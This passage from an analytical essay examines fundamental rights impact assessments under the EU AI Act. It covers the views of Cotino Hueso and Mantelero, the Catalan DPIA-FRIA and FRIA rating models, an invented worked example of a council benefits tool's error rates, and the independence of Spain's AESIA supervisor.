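Cotino recommends cooperation between the people responsible for the two assessments. Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian legal scholar whose work on risk assessment Cotino praises, goes further by supporting a joint DPIA-FRIA model. He rejects the complaint that the AI Act makes organisations do the same assessment twice. The duties overlap only if the system processes personal data and one organisation is both controller and deployer, and even then the FRIA should add to the DPIA instead of repeating it. Mantelero has worked on a joint model with the Catalan authority and considers the first results positive, though he is judging his own project.

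The Catalan authority's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* takes the user through these steps:

1. A general description of the project, with screening questions. They include whether it uses personal data or AI, whether it involves a prohibited practice, and whether a less intrusive method, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results.
2. A detailed description of the data, the processing, the AI system and the organisations involved, which serves both assessments.
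3. Separate decisions on whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.
4. The DPIA, which covers necessity and proportionality, the opinions of the people whose data are involved, controls to protect their rights, and data security.
5. The FRIA, which begins with a planning and scoping questionnaire and continues with tables for rating and managing the risks.

Because the third step keeps the legal duties separate, the company with the CV tool could fill in the shared description, find that Article 27 does not apply and complete only the DPIA. The screening question about less intrusive methods also fits Cotino's view that a deployer should ask whether it needs the system at all.

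With this order, a team that has just finished the long DPIA part may treat the rest as an appendix. The DPIA part takes up 40 of the template's 64 pages and the FRIA part only the last five, though the page count exaggerates the difference because blank tables take little space.

In Casas Baamonde, Cotino expects the GDPR and the AI Act to coexist for a long time and says that it is not at all easy to apply them together or to manage compliance with both. With a shared form, a deployer can describe the system once but still has to work out which law applies to each part of the project.

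### The limits of data protection law

A joint form could also encourage people to treat data protection law as a wild card, a habit Cotino Hueso warns against. He understands that the habit arose when Europe had no specific law on AI and data protection authorities derived detailed duties from the GDPR on data quality, algorithmic bias and explaining how a system works. In the chapter, he calls the GDPR's principles useful and solid.

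But those principles fit AI badly in places. Besides the problems with fixed purposes and minimal data, Cotino mentions that time limits on storage are hard to set when research on the data never stops. Informed consent is also difficult, because an organisation cannot easily tell people about uses it has not yet discovered.

Cotino considers inferred data perhaps the most important problem. The GDPR focuses on the data that go into a system, but AI can infer someone's health, politics or sexual orientation from their location and shopping. The GDPR gives such sensitive information special protection, which an organisation can get around by using other data that indicate it. For example, a CV tool with no field for disability might still mark down candidates with long employment gaps. He therefore wants lawyers to pay more attention to results and inferences than to inputs.

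Cotino has no doubt that inferences about an identifiable person are personal data, but he finds the Court of Justice less clear on whether people can see and correct them. In 2014, the Court refused access to the legal analysis in a residence permit file. In 2017, it allowed access to an exam script and its marking, though candidates could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers. These judgments leave it unclear whether a job applicant could see and correct an AI score.

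These problems affect the DPIA directly. If a team starts from a list of the data it collects, it can describe every field in the CV database correctly and still miss how the score affects candidates. A FRIA starts from the use of the system and the people it affects, so it is more likely to reveal those effects. But an ordinary private employer does not have to carry one out, so for its applicants the DPIA may be the only prior assessment.

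## How Cotino would have the assessment done and checked

In Casas Baamonde, Cotino gives the steps of a FRIA in three sentences. A deployer should assess whether it needs the system, identify the risks to fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level, and document the work properly. Once the system is in use, the deployer should keep assessing and controlling risk. Cotino does not say how to rate a risk or what level is acceptable, and he does not endorse any one method.

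### Whether the organisation needs the system

Article 27 does not require Cotino's first step, but ENNHRI, a network of nearly 50 national human rights institutions in Europe, also wants deployers to decide first whether they need AI at all. It suggests using the "zero questions" from HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights. These ask whether the system is the most appropriate solution, whether the organisation considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did not use the system.

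These questions can stop a project. ENNHRI cites Rotterdam, where assessors using the Dutch government's model concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because they doubted that it could be transparent and lawful enough.

For the council with the benefits software, the answer depends on what is going wrong now. If claims take months because applicants misunderstand the form, a clearer form may help more than a score. ENNHRI also wants deployers to budget at this stage for finding and correcting bias. A council that compares only the licence fee with its officials' wages will underestimate what the software costs.

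### What the provider can and cannot supply

To identify risks, the deployer can start from the provider's work under Article 9 of the AI Act. Cotino says the provider must consider the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, with particular attention to children and other vulnerable groups. The provider tests the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and keeps looking for new risks after the sale. It can choose among international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation.

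The deployer receives only part of this, through the instructions for use under Article 13. These must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could put rights at risk and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

Even good instructions leave out facts that only the deployer has. In an invented example, a council tool checks 10,000 benefit applications, of which 200 are ineligible. The tool flags 160 of the ineligible applications and 490 (5%) of the 9,800 eligible ones. About three in four of the 650 flagged applicants are therefore eligible.

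The tool is still right about 9,470 of the 10,000 applications, so the provider could truthfully advertise 94.7% accuracy, though a tool that flagged nobody would reach 98%. The provider could also report that the tool catches 80% of ineligible applications and wrongly flags 5% of eligible ones. But the result for applicants depends on what share of applications are ineligible. If a fifth were, the same tool would flag 1,600 ineligible applications and 400 eligible ones, so only one flagged applicant in five would be eligible. What the council does after the tool flags someone matters at least as much.

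### The tools Cotino lists

Cotino says that several methods for assessing effects on rights existed before the AI Act. Drawing on Chaveli Donet's chapter in the treatise, he mentions Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool, a United States government tool, the Dutch model used in Rotterdam, and the PIO (principles, indicators and observables) model from a Catalan observatory on AI ethics. He also lists proposals from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the European Law Institute's model rules. He does not compare these methods. He expects the EU's AI Office to offer tools that organisations can adapt.

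The choice matters because the tools measure different things. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) examines the Canadian and Dutch tools in detail, though he has a competing method. The Canadian tool adds up points from six areas. By his count, effects on fundamental rights can contribute at most 20 of the 126 points, while data management can contribute up to 44. An organisation that scores above 80% for its mitigation measures has its total reduced by 15%, and Mantelero finds no evidence for either the threshold or the size of the reduction. A council could lower its score with measures that have little to do with the right most at risk.

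His main complaint about the Dutch model is that it rates how seriously an algorithm interferes with a right but not how likely the harm is. The model also calls for a legal basis that explicitly allows the algorithm, which Mantelero considers unnecessary in a FRIA. Cotino would probably agree with the Dutch model, since he insists that an assessment cannot replace an authorising law.

### The Valencian report

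The closest thing to a method that Cotino has helped write was for a different legal duty. A 2022 transparency law requires the Valencian regional administration to publish a list of the algorithmic and AI systems that affect its procedures or public services. Each entry must explain in understandable terms how the system works, state its level of risk and give a contact point. *La implantación de la transparencia algorítmica*, by Boix Palop, Castellanos Claramunt and colleagues, sets out how the regional government could do this. Cotino coordinated the report and is one of its five authors.

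To judge a system's impact, they consider:

- the area of public activity, and whether the AI Act, then still a draft, would class the use as high-risk
- significant effects beyond those high-risk uses
- whether the system supports decisions about individuals, internal decisions or public policy with a collective impact
- whether officials use it on a mass scale, or in a way that could perpetuate illegality
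- how far it automates the decision, with more risk where no person intervenes directly

The administration then places the system in a high, medium or low class. The variable on public policy would cover the model used to decide which villages keep their clinic, while Article 27 probably would not. In this respect the report fits Cotino's concern with collective harm better than the AI Act does.

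A single risk class for the whole system would not be enough for a FRIA. An official who learns that the benefits software is classed as "high" risk still doesn't know whether the main danger is to privacy or to equal treatment, or what to change.

Boix Palop and colleagues say that a register's information about safeguards should cover impact assessments, mitigation measures, human oversight and audits. They also discuss the confidentiality of assessments, so they are not asking for every page to be published. They want the register to include a statement that no better alternative existed, which an administration can make only if it has taken Cotino's first step.

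### Rating the risks with the Catalan model

Neither Cotino's chapter nor Article 27 contains a scale for rating risks. One published option, which is not Cotino's own method, is the FRIA model that APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, presented to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. Mantelero led the work with a network of data protection officers, and they tried it on four real projects. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) names the Catalan government and the Basque and Croatian data protection authorities among those that have adopted the model.

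Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, rate each right on four scales:

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| Exposure | Few of the people concerned | Some | Most | Nearly all |
| Gravity | Minor | Significant | Serious | Serious or even irreversible |
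| Effort to undo the harm | No real trouble | Some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss | Impossible to undo |

Probability and exposure together give the likelihood, and gravity and effort give the severity. A final matrix combines likelihood and severity into an overall impact on each right. Assessors give ratings in words because nobody can measure discrimination the way they measure temperature. They also may not average across rights, so a tool that barely affects data protection but badly affects free expression is not rated "medium".

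Suppose the invented council stops paying anyone the tool flags until an official has checked the file, which takes two months. The probability of harm to the right to social assistance is very high, because 490 eligible people will wait for their money. Exposure is low, because they are 5% of eligible applicants. Gravity is high if some fall behind with the rent, and so is the effort to undo the harm, since they lose money. Severity is therefore high. Likelihood is harder to settle because it combines "very high" with "low". Mantelero wants experts to fit the matrix to the case and record their choices, which at least lets someone else dispute them.

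Equal treatment needs a separate rating. Suppose that 500 of the eligible applicants speak little Spanish and the tool flags 150 of them, or 30%, compared with under 4% of the other eligible applicants. Exposure for this group rises to medium, revealing possible discrimination that the 5% average concealed. Mantelero makes a similar criticism of HUDERIA, an earlier version of which counted affected people in absolute numbers. If a health system fails all 5,000 patients with a rare disease, that scale puts the harm in its lowest band.

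The council then chooses measures and rates the risks again. It could keep paying people while an official checks their files. The tool would still wrongly flag 490 applicants, but most would face little more than a letter and a phone call. Or the council could set the tool to flag fewer applications. If it flagged only 2% of eligible applications and 120 of the ineligible ones, the council would have 316 files to check, and 196 of them (62%) would still belong to eligible people. The council would also miss 80 ineligible claims instead of 40. Neither change alone deals with the gap for people who speak little Spanish.

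### What happened when organisations used it

One of the four Catalan projects was a university system for predicting which students would drop out. It was meant to show each student's risk in green, yellow or red. During the assessment, the team removed students' access to their own colours to avoid causing them anxiety. It limited teachers to figures for the whole class, so that they would not come to see a few students as failures, and let only tutors see individual predictions. The team also noticed that the system did not account for events such as the death of a close relative.

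These design changes are better evidence for the method than a list of institutions that have adopted it. But the published assessment has faults. The yellow band covers a 20% to 60% chance of dropping out and the red band starts at 50%, so the two overlap. The team also wrote "not applicable" in the field for the most relevant court decisions and legal provisions on rights, although the method relies on case law to judge how serious a harm is. Mantelero and colleagues present the projects as the participants developed them and do not offer them as best practice.

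They report that people with the right experience can finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. This partly answers the worry about bureaucracy, but few small councils have such people. In the trials, someone inside the organisation, usually the data protection officer, drafted the analysis, then discussed it with a FRIA expert and a wider group. ENNHRI fears that deployers will leave the whole job to that officer to save money, which could easily happen in the Catalan process without the expert and the group.

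### Whether a risk to rights can be acceptable

Cotino's wording on acceptable risk is awkward. Taken literally, his sentence has the deployer identify and mitigate risks "que sean aceptables" (that are acceptable), which makes little sense, since the deployer could leave those risks alone. He presumably means that the deployer should reduce risks until they are acceptable. Article 27 does not use the word "acceptable", but Article 9 uses it for the risk that remains after the provider's measures. Cotino may have carried it over, as he discusses the two articles together.

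Mantelero sees the AI Act's acceptance of some risk as a choice in favour of innovation. Legislators tolerate some side effects of a new technology for the sake of its future benefits, much as they did early in the industrial revolution. This is a familiar way to regulate machinery, but it is harder to defend to an eligible applicant who has lost two months' rent so that the council could save officials' time.

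ENNHRI says a FRIA should primarily aim to prevent violations of fundamental rights, and that a deployer should not use a system incompatible with those rights. It does not demand zero risk and accepts that deployers must set priorities, but it wants severity to count for more than likelihood, so that a very severe harm gets attention even if it is unlikely.

In a footnote to the 2024 article, Mantelero writes that mitigation should only make harm less likely, because making it less severe would mean accepting some damage to a right. Yet Mantelero's 2025 model has a column for the severity that remains after mitigation, and teams repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the footnote's rule, paying people during the check would not be enough, and the council would also have to reduce the number of wrongful flags.

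The same footnote cites a more workable position from the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who write about data protection. They argue that an operation that would clearly violate a fundamental right cannot lawfully go ahead, so the assessment is for cases where a violation is uncertain. This limits what "acceptable" can mean. The council may accept a small chance that a letter upsets someone, but if it knows that the tool discriminates against people who speak little Spanish, a favourable rating elsewhere cannot make the discrimination lawful.

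A competing right can also justify a restriction, but under the Catalan model the team can make that argument only after rating each right. In the university project, the team accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of students' education. Saving money would not justify a restriction in the same way. Mantelero gives the example of a system that tracks drivers in real time, where proven savings in traffic management do not reduce the intrusion.

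Cotino does not take part in this dispute, but he insists that an authorising law is necessary and that mitigation cannot replace it, which points towards the stricter reading.

### Records and monitoring

Cotino asks for proper documentation but does not say who should be able to read it. ENNHRI wants deployers to publish the findings in public registers, with narrow exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. It argues that people cannot challenge a harm they cannot find out about. The public summary that the AI Act will require from public bodies may not be detailed enough for this. For example, a summary saying that the council "identified and mitigated bias risks" would not tell an applicant about the 30%.

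Article 27 relies on the deployer to notice that its assessment is out of date. ENNHRI prefers periodic reviews throughout the system's life, which is closer to the continuing control that Cotino describes. The council would have to plan for these reviews from the start. If officials check only the flagged files, they will learn how many flags were wrong but never find the 40 ineligible claims that the tool missed. They would also need to check a random sample of the other files and record enough about applicants to compare groups, which raises data protection questions.

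### Who supervises the deployer

Under the division of work Cotino expects, the council would send its FRIA to AESIA. In Casas Baamonde, he argues that AESIA does not fully meet the independence standards of either the AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Its 2023 statute provides for autonomy and technical independence, but also makes its director answerable to a secretary of state, a political office-holder who presides over the agency and carries out some of its functions. A ministry that uses a high-risk system could therefore have to send its assessment to an agency run by another part of the same government.

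Cotino measures AESIA's independence against that of the data protection authority, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. He thinks an authority needs more independence the closer its work comes to fundamental rights. He also gives three reasons for requiring less independence of AESIA. The bodies that supervise lifts, vehicles and toys are not independent either, and this has caused no significant problems. The most sensitive areas, policing and justice, should go to other authorities. And AESIA is unlikely to rule on individuals' claims. He still concludes that AESIA should be more independent than it is, because its remit will be so broad and many of the systems it supervises will affect rights.

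The AI Act lets people complain to the market surveillance authority, but Cotino, following the legal scholar López-Tarruella, considers this weaker than the right to complain under the GDPR. The authority takes the complaint into account when it decides whether to investigate. If applicants cannot make AESIA rule on their case, they depend more on its willingness to act against another public body, which may be a reason for concern.

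Cotino described the independence of the AEPD as beyond doubt. He now heads it, so if he argued today for giving it more of the supervision, he would also be arguing for his own agency. A draft law on AI governance that the Spanish government approved in March 2025 proposed dividing supervision among AESIA, the AEPD and several sector regulators.

Other bodies besides AESIA could look into the council's tool. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a high-risk system and ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. According to ENNHRI, at least 15 EU countries, including Spain, have given this role to their national human rights institution.
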